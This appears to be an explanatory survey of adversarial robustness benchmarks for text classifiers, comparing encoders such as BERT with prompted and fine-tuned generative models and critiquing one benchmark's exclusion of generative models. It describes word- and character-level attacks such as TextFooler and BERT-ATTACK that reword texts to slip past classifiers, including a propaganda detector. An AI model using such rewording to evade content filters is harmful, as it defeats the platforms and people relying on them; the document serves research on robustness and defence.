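# Generative language models and encoders in adversarial robustness benchmarks for text classification

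## How do encoders and generative models classify text, and how is robustness measured?

Text classification assigns a text a label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, spam or not spam for an email, or one of several topics for a news story. Online platforms use it to filter posts, and some users have good reason to try to get past the filter. An adversarial robustness benchmark measures how well a classifier performs when an attacker rewords texts to make it fail. Most such benchmarks have tested encoders, the family of language models that includes BERT and RoBERTa. Some researchers leave out generative language models such as Llama, Qwen and GPT.

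Encoders and generative models, also called decoders, work in mostly the same way. Both split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers that turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one encoder and one decoder, on the same data, in sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models in a pair differed only in their attention and their training task. Attention is the mechanism by which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens. It runs in both directions in an encoder, while each token in a decoder draws only on the tokens before it. Encoders are trained to fill in hidden tokens, and decoders are trained to predict the next one.

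That second exercise lets a decoder generate text. Encoders cannot easily do this, so they have lost much of their popularity, but they are still heavily used for tasks that don't require generated text. Weller and colleagues cite 90 million downloads of BERT's base version in March 2025, and new encoders still appear, including the 31-million-parameter model in *ModernELECTRA* (2026).

### Four routes from a review to a label

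Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) use the one-line film review "A three-hour cinema master class" as their running example in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*. The review is clearly positive, and a language model can assign that label in at least four ways.

The standard way to classify a review with an encoder is to add a classification head and fine-tune. The encoder puts a special token in front of the review, and because attention runs in both directions, that token's final vector draws on every word. In the 150-million-parameter encoder of Weller and colleagues, this vector holds 768 numbers. The head is a small table of weights with one row per class, so for the two classes "positive" and "negative" it needs 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. Multiplying the table by the vector gives one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities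 that add up to 1. Fine-tuning adjusts the head, and usually the encoder too, on labelled reviews until the correct label tends to get the higher probability. The resulting model can only classify reviews as "positive" or "negative".

An engineer can also add a classification head to a generative model. The model normally ends in an output layer that scores every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and the engineer replaces that layer with one that scores each class. The head reads the vector of the last token rather than the first, because each token's vector contains no information about the text after it. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, append an end-of-text token to the input for this purpose, and *Dual-Tuned Experts* (2026) describes much the same arrangement for Llama 3. Training need not change the original weights. Yousefiramandi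 and Cooney froze them and trained only the head and some small added matrices, in one case about 12 million parameters on top of a Llama model with 3.2 billion. The resulting model can no longer generate text, but a user can give it text and get class probabilities, just as with the fine-tuned encoder.

The route most people now associate with large language models leaves the model alone and puts a question to it. Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, a benchmark of 22 datasets, does this zero-shot, meaning with no labelled examples at all. The prompt tells the model that it is a text classifier, shows it the text, lists the possible labels with a letter in front of each, and asks for exactly one letter. For the film review, A might stand for positive and B for negative. The model then makes a single forward pass, one run of the prompt through its layers, which yields a score for every token that could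 come next. Aarab keeps only the scores of the option letters and applies softmax to those:

p(A) = exp(score of A) / [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]

Suppose the model gives A (positive) a probability of 0.60, B (negative) 0.20, and all other tokens a combined 0.20. The calculation discards the other tokens and rescales the rest, returning 0.75 for positive and 0.25 for negative. The result is always one of the permitted labels, even if the model would have generated something else. *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (2026) uses the same method, which it calls fixed answer codes.

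The alternative is to let the model write an answer and then search it for a label. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, tried both methods on 15 sets of article abstracts, where the model had to decide whether each article belonged in a systematic review. In their first experiment, which asked for a plain yes or no, at most 0.03% of answers were unusable for any dataset and prompt. In one such answer, about an abstract on beta blockers, the model wrote that the full article would be needed and ended with "I'd say: Maybe." The evaluation program recorded this as a no because that was the more common class. Parsing is the only choice when the company that runs a model doesn't give outsiders its token probabilities. According to Proboszcz and Cichosz, GPT-4.1 was the last OpenAI series to offer them when they wrote the paper.

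This route has several variants. A few-shot prompt includes some labelled examples. Some prompts ask for reasoning before the label, a practice that *TextReasoningBench* (2026) examines. A developer can also fine-tune the model to write the label, as Yousefiramandi and Cooney did in the second half of their comparison. The fine-tuned model still generates text, but it has been trained for the task rather than only prompted.

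Min and colleagues turn the question round. They match each label with a phrase, "It was great" for positive and "It was terrible" for negative. A conventional prompted model, which they call a direct model, compares how probable the two phrases are after the review. Their channel model starts from the phrase and computes how probable the review is after it, multiplying together the probabilities of its tokens one by one. It does so once for "It was great" and once for "It was terrible". Bayes' rule then converts the two results into what the user wants:

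p(label | text) = p(text | label) × p(label) / p(text)

The denominator is the same for both labels, so it does not affect which one is more probable. Suppose a review has a probability of 3 in a trillion after "It was great" and 1 in a trillion after "It was terrible". If both labels are equally common, the positive label has a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. If nine reviews in ten are negative, that probability falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. Min and colleagues assume equally common labels, so the prediction in their experiments depends only on the text probabilities. This kind of classifier has to account for every word of the review, including words with no bearing on whether the critic liked the film.

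### Two meanings of "generative"

The channel model is a generative classifier, a term that is easy to confuse with "generative language model". A language model is called generative because it produces text, whereas in statistics a classifier is called generative if it models the joint probability of texts and labels, p(text, label). Such a classifier therefore models how likely a text is under each label. A discriminative classifier estimates only p(label | text) and does not model the probability of the text.

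Under the statistical definition, an encoder with a classification head is discriminative. So is a Llama model, whether it has a classification head or reads a review and replies with a letter that stands for a label. *TextReasoningBench* defines prompted classification as finding the label with the highest p(label | prompt and text), which is the discriminative probability p(label | text) with an instruction added. Most classification with generative language models is therefore discriminative.

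In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained small decoders from scratch on texts with their labels attached. Two of their variants, one generative and one discriminative, differ mainly in where the label goes. In the generative variant the label comes first, so a training sequence would be "positive" followed by the review. To classify a new text, the program puts each candidate label in front of it in turn and picks the one that makes the text most probable. In the discriminative variant the label comes last, so the model reads the review once and predicts the label as the next token.

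Both orders are legitimate ways to split up the same joint probability:

p(text, label) = p(label) × p(text | label) = p(text) × p(label | text)

The label-last model learns both p(text) and p(label | text) during training. When it classifies a text, only p(label | text) affects the result, because p(text) is the same for every label. Kasa and colleagues call this variant "pseudo-generative". Min and colleagues had noted earlier that a model that multiplies p(label | text) by p(text) is, strictly speaking, generative but not a channel model, so how to categorize the label-last model is partly a matter of convention.

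The order of text and label changes how an altered word enters the prediction. A label-last model predicts the label from context that includes the altered word, while a label-first model starts with a clean label and scores the text, altered word included, under every label. Evidence that generative classifiers are robust or fragile therefore does not carry over to a prompted Llama without separate tests. The label-first order also takes more computation. One of Aarab's datasets sorts bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request, so a label-first classifier would have to score each message 77 times, while a label-last one needs a single pass.

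### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a text altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although the correct label has not changed. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) gives an example from BODEGA, its benchmark for misinformation classifiers. One task is to recognise sentences that use propaganda techniques. A sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" said that the Trump administration was firm with Russia. The classifier, a small recurrent network of an older type than BERT, correctly labelled it as propaganda with 94.76% certainty. The attack program BERT-ATTACK tried 26 rewordings, and the one that worked replaced "Despite" with "Given". The classifier then labelled the sentence as free of propaganda, with 54.65% certainty, even though the loaded phrase about hysteria was still there.

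The condition about the correct label is harder to meet in text than in images, where the idea of adversarial examples became established. An attacker can add noise to a photograph that no viewer will notice, but every change to a sentence is visible and may alter its meaning. In another BODEGA example, the classifier had to decide whether a passage describing *Hannah and Her Sisters* as a 1986 film supported the claim that it is an American film of 1986. The attack changed the year in the claim to 1987, and the classifier changed its answer. The new answer was correct because the claim was now false, but the program still counted the attack as a success.

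Benchmarks guard against changes in meaning with approximate checks, such as a cap on how much of the text may change or a minimum score from a program that measures similarity. These checks help but are imperfect. Przybyła and colleagues read 80 of the highest-scoring attacks on the recurrent network and found 14 in which the meaning had shifted so far that the original label might no longer apply.

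Attacks also differ in the size of the unit they change. Character-level attacks insert, delete, swap or replace letters, which might turn the film review into "A three-hour cinema mastre class". Word-level attacks replace whole words, usually with near-synonyms, as in "A three-hour film master class". Sentence-level attacks paraphrase the sentence, as in "For three hours this film teaches you what cinema is." In *Learning to Attack*, Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020) consider word-level attacks the most effective overall. They argue that character changes are easy to defend against and that paraphrases are not guaranteed to preserve the label.

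### What the attacker knows and what the benchmark counts

Zang and colleagues also sort attackers by their access to the model under attack. Gradient-based attackers have full (white-box) access, including the weights, and can calculate how a small change at each point of the input would change the output. Score-based attackers can submit texts and get back the probability of each class, so they can tell whether a substitution that didn't change the label still brought the model closer to an error. Decision-based attackers get back only the label. Blind attackers have to alter the text without any feedback.

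Any access short of white-box is often called black-box, though usage varies. Przybyła and colleagues call their setting grey-box because the attacker gets probabilities, a general description of the model and its training data, but not its weights. A classification head produces probabilities by default. A generative model whose written answer is parsed by a program provides only a label, which makes it a target for decision-based attacks unless the operator also releases token probabilities.

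Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, a benchmark of defences against such attacks, report five figures that recur throughout this literature:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test texts that the model classifies correctly.
- Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the model still classifies correctly once the attack has done its work.
- Attack success rate is the share of originally correct texts that the attack turns into errors.
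- Performance drop rate is the relative fall in accuracy: 1 − (accuracy under attack / clean accuracy).
- Number of queries is how many times, on average, the attack has to call the model in order to succeed with one text.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly and an attack turns 600 of those 900 into errors. Clean accuracy is 90% and accuracy under attack is 30%. The attack success rate is 600/900, or 67%, and the performance drop rate is 1 − 30/90, also 67%. If the 600 successes took 90,000 calls to the model in total, the average number of queries per success is 150. Real attacks can need far more. Zang and colleagues mention a score-based attack that averaged over 2,000 queries per adversarial example.

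Papers define attack success rate differently. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), for instance, divides the number of wrong predictions by the total number of adversarial examples. Anyone comparing success rates from two papers therefore has to check which denominator each one uses.

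## Why did one benchmark leave generative models out?

Wang and Lin presented their benchmark at the COLING conference in January 2025 and explained in an appendix why it contains no generative model. The benchmark compares defences, meaning ways of training a classifier so that attacks on it fail more often. Most of their reasons would apply equally to a benchmark of undefended models.

### Six datasets, four encoders, eight defences

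Four of the six datasets are ordinary classification tasks. SST2 and MR contain sentences from film reviews, which the model labels positive or negative. MRPC contains pairs of sentences from the news, and the model decides whether they mean the same thing. In SciTail, it decides whether one sentence follows from another. SIQA and CSQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense, with three and five options per question, respectively.

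Wang and Lin fine-tuned the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which have 109 to 184 million parameters. They added BGE-M3, a newer encoder with 567 million parameters that developers mostly use to turn texts into vectors for search. They attacked each model with TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms, and TextBugger, which also misspells them. On the common-sense tests, they used only RoBERTa and TextFooler. They attacked all the test texts, rather than just a sample as earlier papers often did, and ran the attacks on a single Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card.

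Each encoder appears in nine versions per dataset, one with ordinary training and one for each of eight defences. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT are forms of adversarial training, which shifts the vectors of a text's tokens slightly in a direction that increases the model's error and trains the model to give the correct label anyway. The other defences mostly target overconfidence. Label smoothing, in a standard and an adversarial version, sets the training target for the correct label a little below 100%, and Flooding-X stops the training error from falling below a chosen level. TTSO divides the class scores by 10 during training, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Scores of 4 and 0 would normally give the first class a probability of 98%, but the division lowers it to 60%.

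TTSO++ is Wang and Lin's own variant. It replaces the fixed divisor of 10 with 10 + 0.5 × H, where H is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how unsure the model is. With two classes, H cannot exceed 0.69, so the divisor stays between 10 and 10.35 and the variant is very close to the original.

Without a defence, the encoders lost most of their accuracy under attack. On SST2, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 91.5% to 6.6%, RoBERTa's from 93.8% to 7.8% and DeBERTa's from 95.2% to 8.6%. BGE-M3 did no better than BERT. TextBugger was less damaging, leaving accuracy between 28% and 40%. Adversarial training barely helped against TextFooler, reaching 11% at best, whereas TTSO++ kept DeBERTa at 56% without lowering its clean accuracy. Plain TTSO reached 55%.

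Some of that gain may be an artefact. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) made an ordinary DeBERTa model extremely overconfident by rescaling its class scores at test time, which leaves every prediction the same. Its accuracy under TextFooler on the MR reviews rose from 18% to 54%. TextFooler searches for words whose replacement lowers the probability of the correct label, and it gets almost no signal when that probability stays near 100%. TTSO comes from the same paper, which presents it as a source of genuine robustness. But Raina and colleagues also urge researchers to rescale the scores at test time in every robustness evaluation, to check that any gain is real. Wang and Lin do not report doing this, so their scores for defended models are less reliable than their finding that undefended encoders collapse.

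### The argument from clean accuracy

Wang and Lin excluded generative models mainly because of their low accuracy on unaltered text. In preliminary experiments, Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B had lower clean accuracy than encoders a fraction of their size. Wang and Lin conclude that publishing a high accuracy under attack or a low attack success rate for such models would be misleading without considering how poorly they did before the attack. An extreme example is a program that labels every review positive. Its attack success rate would be zero because no rewording could change its answer, so a ranking by that figure alone would put it first.

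Their evidence is a table of clean accuracy on three of the six datasets. They ran Llama, Phi and the encoders themselves and copied the figures for Mistral and ChatGPT from two earlier papers. "With reasoning" means that the prompt asked the model to reason before answering.

| Model | Labelled examples | SST2 (%) | MR (%) | MRPC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | full training set | 91.5 | 85.6 | 84.4 |
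| RoBERTa-base | full training set | 93.8 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| DeBERTa-base | full training set | 95.2 | 90.7 | 87.9 |
| Phi3-3.8B | none | 85.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi3-3.8B, with reasoning | none | 87.2 | 83.4 | 74.3 |
| Llama3-8B | none | 89.5 | 83.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama3-8B, with reasoning | none | 90.1 | 84.1 | 78.5 |
| Mistral-7B | none | – | 86.5 | 67.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | – | 88.9 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | none | 92 | – | 66 |
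| ChatGPT-3.5 | 1 | 96 | – | 66 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 5 | 98 | – | 76 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, with reasoning | none | 96 | – | 78 |

Llama and Phi scored below every encoder in every column, as Wang and Lin say, but the size of the gap depends on the task. "Perform poorly" is a fair description of their results on MRPC, where the two models scored 74% to 78% and the encoders scored 84% to 88%. It is harsh for the two sets of film reviews, where Llama with reasoning came within 1.5 points of BERT.

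The copied rows give less support for excluding generative models. ChatGPT with five examples scored 98% on SST2, above all three encoders, and Mistral with five examples beat both BERT and RoBERTa on MR. Five examples also raised both models' MRPC scores by 9 or 10 points. Wang and Lin report no five-example runs for Llama or Phi, the two models they tested themselves. Those models therefore had no labelled data, while the encoders had learned from 3,668 labelled pairs for MRPC and 6,920 labelled sentences for SST2. People may well use the two kinds of model this way in practice, but the table then compares fine-tuning with prompting as much as it compares encoders with generative models.

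### Fifty sentences

ChatGPT's 98% would be the best single argument against Wang and Lin's position if the test set were larger. In *Can ChatGPT Understand Too?*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2023) drew only 25 random items per class because they had limited access to ChatGPT. SST2 and MRPC have two classes, so each score is based on 50 items, and one item changes it by two percentage points. ChatGPT labelled 49 of 50 sentences correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 89% to almost 100%. That range includes the scores of all three encoders.

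Wang and Lin report this figure next to encoder scores from the full test set of 1,821 sentences. The fairer comparison comes from Zhong and colleagues, who had tested encoders on the same 50 sentences. BERT-base labelled 44 of them correctly and RoBERTa-base 48, so ChatGPT with five examples led RoBERTa by one sentence.

On MRPC, the small sample supports Wang and Lin. ChatGPT with five examples judged 38 of 50 pairs correctly, while BERT-base and RoBERTa-base each judged 45 correctly. Without examples, ChatGPT recognised 88% of the paraphrases but only 44% of the pairs that were not paraphrases. It typically failed by judging two sentences equivalent when both described a rise or fall in some value but gave different amounts. Zhong and colleagues raised ChatGPT's score to 41 of 50 with examples that included worked reasoning. Wang and Lin's table omits this result, but it is still below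 the encoders' scores.

Zhong and colleagues list the small sample among their limitations, and they checked its effect on one dataset, RTE, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. ChatGPT without examples scored 88% on the 50-item sample and 83.8% on the full data. On the sample, it beat all four encoders they tested, including the large version of RoBERTa, which scored 84%. SciTail is the same kind of task, but Wang and Lin give no generative result for it.

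The Mistral figures have a different problem. Raina and colleagues measured Mistral with five examples at 88.92% on MR, practically tied with their own DeBERTa at 88.96%. Wang and Lin put that Mistral figure in a table with their own DeBERTa, which scored 90.71% on the same dataset, so the gap grew to almost two points. Raina and colleagues also found Mistral slightly ahead of DeBERTa (94.0% against 93.8%) on AG News, a dataset of news topics that is not in Wang and Lin's benchmark. Mistral was behind on three other datasets, by 11 points on MRPC and by 4 to 5 points on the other two.

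Wang and Lin also cite *(Chat)GPT v BERT* (2024) in support. That paper compares how well ChatGPT-3.5 and BERT detect changes in the meaning of words over time. ChatGPT was slightly worse than BERT on long-term changes and much worse on short-term ones, but none of the benchmark's six datasets involves a similar task.

The table supports a narrower claim than the one Wang and Lin make. Some prompted models from 2023 and 2024, all since overtaken by newer ones, were clearly worse than fine-tuned encoders at recognising paraphrases and about level with the weaker encoders at judging film reviews.

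### An encoder at 60%

A rule that leaves models out for low clean accuracy should apply to encoders too. On CSQA, a common-sense test with five options, Wang and Lin's undefended RoBERTa answered 59.9% of questions correctly before any attack, which is lower than any generative score in their table. They kept it in the benchmark, reported that its accuracy fell to 48.2% under TextFooler, and ranked the defences by how much of that fall they prevented.

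One could argue that 60% is respectable on a five-option question, where guessing yields 20%, and that accuracy is low only if other models do better on the same task. By that standard, RoBERTa is the weaker model. In Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 scores 80.2% on CSQA with ten examples in the prompt, and the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scores 79.0%. On SIQA, with five examples, they score 76.6% and 73.9%, compared with 71.2% for Wang and Lin's RoBERTa. Phi-3 and Llama 3 belong to the two model families that Wang and Lin excluded for poor accuracy.

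The SIQA result is less reliable than the CSQA result. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the base version of the same Llama model scored 49.5% on SIQA, far below RoBERTa, but 75.0% on CSQA. So which kind of model does better on SIQA depends on the version and the prompt. On CSQA, the generative models lead by at least 15 points in both reports.

A simpler way to address the worry about misleading figures is to print clean accuracy next to the robustness scores. Wang and Lin do this for every encoder and every defence, so readers can see that RoBERTa started from 60% on CSQA and from 94% on SST2. They could have done the same for Llama. Their data cannot show how far low clean accuracy distorts each robustness score for generative models, because their preliminary experiments cover only clean accuracy and they publish no attack on a generative model. Their paper therefore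 doesn't show whether Llama would have had a high accuracy under attack or a low attack success rate, the figures they feared would mislead.

### Cost

The practical objection is easier to accept. Against the undefended DeBERTa on SST2, TextFooler needed about 97 queries per text, or more than 150,000 for the test set. Wang and Lin report results for 306 such combinations of model, dataset, defence and attack, all run on one graphics card. Llama3-8B has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT-base, so they could hardly have run the same tests on it with that equipment.

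Many companies also use fine-tuned encoders for classification because they are small and cheap, so a benchmark restricted to them is still useful. But Wang and Lin kept PGD in the benchmark even though it made training on MRPC ten times as slow as ordinary training. They listed its running time in a table and advised against using it on a large scale. They could have handled an expensive generative model in the same way, perhaps by testing it on a sample of the texts, although they criticise other researchers for sampling. Cost explains why they did not run the experiment, but it is no reason to think the results would have been meaningless.

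### Prompts and formats

Wang and Lin also object to how generative models have to be evaluated. A classification head works the same way on every dataset, but with a generative model, researchers have to choose a prompt and a way of reading the answer for each one. Wang and Lin argue that this introduces bias and makes results hard to reproduce. They add that it is hard to separate the quality of the model from the effect of the prompt. If Llama fails on MRPC, for example, the cause might be the model or the wording of the prompt.

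There is good evidence that prompts matter, some of it from model developers. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* notes that putting two hash signs before the question could noticeably improve Phi-3's results on many benchmarks, though the reported runs left them out. Zhong and colleagues found that ChatGPT's score on a grammar task changed depending on which single example they put in the prompt. However, the Llama team varied the option labels, answer order and prompt wording on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and described their models as robust to these changes, especially the largest, which has 405 billion parameters.

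This objection weakens Wang and Lin's own accuracy argument. If a prompted model's score depends as much on the prompt as on the model, then 76.9% on MRPC is poor evidence that Llama cannot recognise paraphrases. The paper doesn't include the prompts for the Llama and Phi runs, which makes the score even harder to interpret.

Fine-tuned encoders have the same problem, because their scores depend on the training recipe. Wang and Lin picked the best of three learning rates by accuracy on validation data, but they describe no comparable search for a good prompt. The objection also applies only to prompted models. A Llama model with a classification head needs no prompt, and Wang and Lin do not discuss that option.

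### A literature built on encoders

Their last reason is continuity. Researchers developed most existing attacks and defences on encoders, so a new benchmark that uses encoders can reuse the same tools and compare its results with earlier ones. Raina and colleagues had given the same reason a year earlier, along with two others that Wang and Lin repeat: the accuracy of fine-tuned encoders and their wide use in industry. Continuity is a sound reason for any one paper to use encoders, but if every new benchmark cited the previous ones to justify that choice, generative models would be left out indefinitely.

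The benchmark also relies on old tools. Wang and Lin acknowledge that TextAttack, the software library they used for both attacks, contains only methods developed before 2021. These methods predate ChatGPT.

A better reason, which Wang and Lin do not give, is that all eight defences they compare change how a model trains on the task. A prompted model does no such training, so adversarial training, label smoothing and TTSO have nothing to change, and at most it could have appeared as an undefended reference point. This would justify leaving prompted models out of the main comparison however accurate they were. It would not justify excluding a generative model fine-tuned with a classification head, since label smoothing and TTSO need only class scores and labelled examples. Consistent with this, Wang and Lin suggest in their limitations section that future work attack decoder-based models and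 try the benchmark's defences on them.

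## Are generative models less accurate at classification?

Wang and Lin compare prompted models with fine-tuned encoders that differ from them in architecture, size, and training on task labels. Other researchers have measured both kinds of model's accuracy on unattacked text in ways that help to separate these factors. Some withheld task labels from both kinds, some trained both on them, and one group also kept size and pretraining data the same.

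| Encoder | Generative model | Differences besides architecture | Which is more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Prompted | Task labels and size | Depends on the task; the newest generative models are about level on sentiment and emotion |
| No task labels | Prompted | Usually size | Generative models on topics, encoders on intents |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Usually size | Often the generative model if it is much larger |
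| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | None except the pretraining task | Encoders, by 2 to 4 points on the one task tested |

Many of these studies report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts assigned to the class that belong to it) and recall (the share of texts in the class that the model labels correctly). Macro-F1 is the average over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. All F1 scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100. If 95 of 100 messages are neutral and 5 are angry, a model that always predicts "neutral" has an accuracy of 95% but a macro-F1 of 49.

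### Fine-tuned encoders against prompted models

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) with two prompted commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The English datasets were SST-2, AG News (four topics), IMDB (whole film reviews) and DBPedia (encyclopedia entries in 14 categories). The table gives macro-F1 for all but DBPedia. "With examples" means that the prompt included a few labelled texts per class.

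| Dataset | Training texts for encoders | Best encoder | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, with examples | Claude | Claude, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 | 47,144 | 94.4 | 87.0 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 94.4 |
| AG News | 120,000 | 94.6 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 91.4 | 90.6 |

On DBPedia, BERT and DistilBERT both scored 99.4, and the best prompted model scored 98.8. So the generative models were ahead on one dataset, level on another when Claude was given examples, and behind on two. The SST-2 scores cannot be compared with Wang and Lin's, because Valdes Gonzalez made a new split with 10,103 test items.

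Generative models trail encoders most clearly on AG News. Valdes Gonzalez attributes this to a mismatch between prompting and the boundaries of the four topics. A story about a software company's profits could count as business or as technology, and an encoder learns from 120,000 labelled stories how the dataset's makers separated the two. A few examples in a prompt evidently don't convey this, since they raised GPT-4o's score by less than two points and slightly lowered Claude's.

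Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, covered more ground, with four tasks in eight languages, or 32 datasets in all. The models had to judge the sentiment of tweets, assign Bible verses to topics, and sort requests to a voice assistant, first into 18 broad scenarios and then into 60 specific intents. Vajjala and Shimangaud fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT and prompted GPT-4. They also used Qwen2.5-7B both ways, which makes it possible to see what task labels do for one generative model. These are the average accuracies over the eight languages, in percent:

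| Task | Classes | Training texts per language | GPT-4, prompted | Qwen, prompted | Qwen, fine-tuned | BERT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 3 | 1,839 | 66.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 56.0 |
| Bible topics | 6 | 860 | 51.6 | 34.8 | 63.9 | 64.0 |
| Scenarios | 18 | 12,000 | 63.1 | 58.9 | 90.0 | 88.9 |
| Intents | 60 | 12,000 | 66.4 | 53.4 | 86.0 | 84.5 |

GPT-4 beat BERT by 10 points on sentiment but trailed it by 12 to 26 points on the other three tasks. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy by about 30 points on each of those three tasks, bringing it level with BERT or slightly above. This suggests that the prompted models trailed mainly because they had not been trained on labeled examples, rather than because generative models are bad at sorting texts into many classes.

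Part of Qwen's gain may come from answering more often with the label alone. Vajjala and Shimangaud counted an answer as wrong if the model added an explanation to the label, which happened in up to 10% of cases for some of the open models. That is still far less than 30 points. On sentiment, the small training sets may have lowered the fine-tuned models' scores, and results varied widely by language. BERT scored 33% on Hindi tweets, about the same as random guessing among three classes, but 68% on French ones, where GPT-4 scored 54%.

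In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), prompted models also did badly on a specialised task, classifying 2,000 records of political conflict. The best, Gemini Flash, scored 65.9%, compared with 79.7% for ConfliBERT, a fine-tuned encoder with 110 million parameters.

### Results from late 2026

GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are no longer current. Two studies from October and November 2026 compare newer generative models with fine-tuned encoders, and in both the accuracy gap has mostly closed.

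Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026), in *NEPSEE*, collected sentences from tweets by Nepali politicians and journalists. They fine-tuned encoders on 2,235 labelled sentences and tested all models on another 479. With three classes (negative, neutral and positive), Claude Opus 5.5 had a macro-F1 of 89.6 without any labelled examples, and the best encoder, NepBERTa, had 87.7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points in NepBERTa's favour to 5.1 in Claude's, so neither model is clearly better.

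On a five-point scale that separates strong from mild sentiment, Claude had a macro-F1 score of 83.8 and the best encoder 73.4. This lead is statistically significant, but it depends on the metric. Only 14 training sentences were labelled purely as strongly negative and 43 purely as strongly positive, so the encoders learned little about the extremes, and macro-F1 gives these rare classes the same weight as common ones. In plain accuracy, which robustness benchmarks normally report, NepBERTa and Claude were almost identical, at 86.3% and 86.2%.

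Baral and colleagues also show how much an encoder's score can depend on its setup. By default, NepBERTa's tokenizer deletes almost 45% of the vowel signs and other marks attached to Nepali letters. Correcting this setting raised NepBERTa's three-class score from 79.3 to 87.7. This 8.4-point gain is more than four times the remaining gap to Claude, so a comparison using the default setting would have shown a clear win for the generative model.

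Their study is unusual in measuring how often people agree on the labels. On the 4,943 sentences that two annotators rated independently, they chose the same one of three classes only 65.5% of the time. The benchmark keeps only sentences on which they agreed, so scores close to 90, for both encoders and generative models, apply to the easier part of the material.

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Luna and three decision models with two encoders. A decision model receives a question with a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each answer instead of text. At least two of the three run on generative models, including OpenAI's, which uses GPT-6 Luna itself. The models had to recognise joy, sadness, anger or fear in social media posts from ten datasets in five languages. Both encoders were multilingual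 models that their developers had already trained on emotions, and Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned them again on each dataset.

On average, the three best systems without task labels, one of which was GPT-6 Luna, scored about one point of macro-F1 below an encoder fine-tuned on the dataset in question. Piccolo and colleagues do not call the systems equivalent, because they had decided to do so only if the data ruled out a difference of more than two points, and their data cannot rule out a gap of four or five. Even if the true difference were zero, they would have needed test sets four to seven times larger to show equivalence reliably.

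The average also hides large differences in both directions, of up to 22 points on single datasets. Fine-tuning won by a wide margin only on GoEmotions, which has 24,802 training texts. The other nine datasets have between 1,305 and 4,257. This fits the results on AG News and the voice assistant requests, where encoders did well after training on many labelled texts. The source of the labels matters too. When Piccolo and colleagues trained an encoder on one dataset and tested it on another, it scored 8 to 15 points below the best systems without task labels.

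Neither study includes GPT-6 Astra. *VRLLM* (2026) does, but its data are a company's transaction records, written as field names and values. Astra classified 10,000 of these records much better than earlier generative models did without training on the task, though the paper concludes that precise scores still require such training. There seems to be no published comparison of Astra with fine-tuned encoders on ordinary sentences.

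### When neither kind has task labels

An encoder without a trained classification head can still classify a text if the labels are described in words. Aarab compared three methods of this kind against prompted generative models. Suppose the possible topics of a news story are sport and politics. An encoder trained on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, can score whether "This text is about sport" follows from the story. An embedding model turns the story and each description into vectors and picks the description whose vector is closest in direction to the story's. A reranker, a model that search engines use to sort results, scores how relevant each description is to the story.

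Aarab tested 38 models on 22 English datasets. The table shows the model with the highest average macro-F1 in each family. The header gives the number of datasets per task type.

| Family | Best model | All (22) | Topic (11) | Sentiment (6) | Intent (3) | Emotion (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder without further training | BERT-large | 30 | 34 | 38 | 15 | 8 |
| Encoder trained on NLI | DeBERTa-v3-large | 60 | 50 | 90 | 45 | 42 |
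| Embedding model | GTE-large | 62 | 54 | 85 | 59 | 37 |
| Prompted generative model | Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 67 | 69 | 84 | 46 | 36 |
| Reranker | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 72 | 66 | 92 | 70 | 49 |

Mistral-Nemo scores at least five points higher overall than the best encoders, but it has many times more parameters. Its lead comes entirely from the topic datasets, which make up half the benchmark. If each of the four task types counted equally, Mistral-Nemo and GTE-large would both average 59. The ranking of the two families therefore depends on Aarab's choice of datasets as much as on any general difference in ability.

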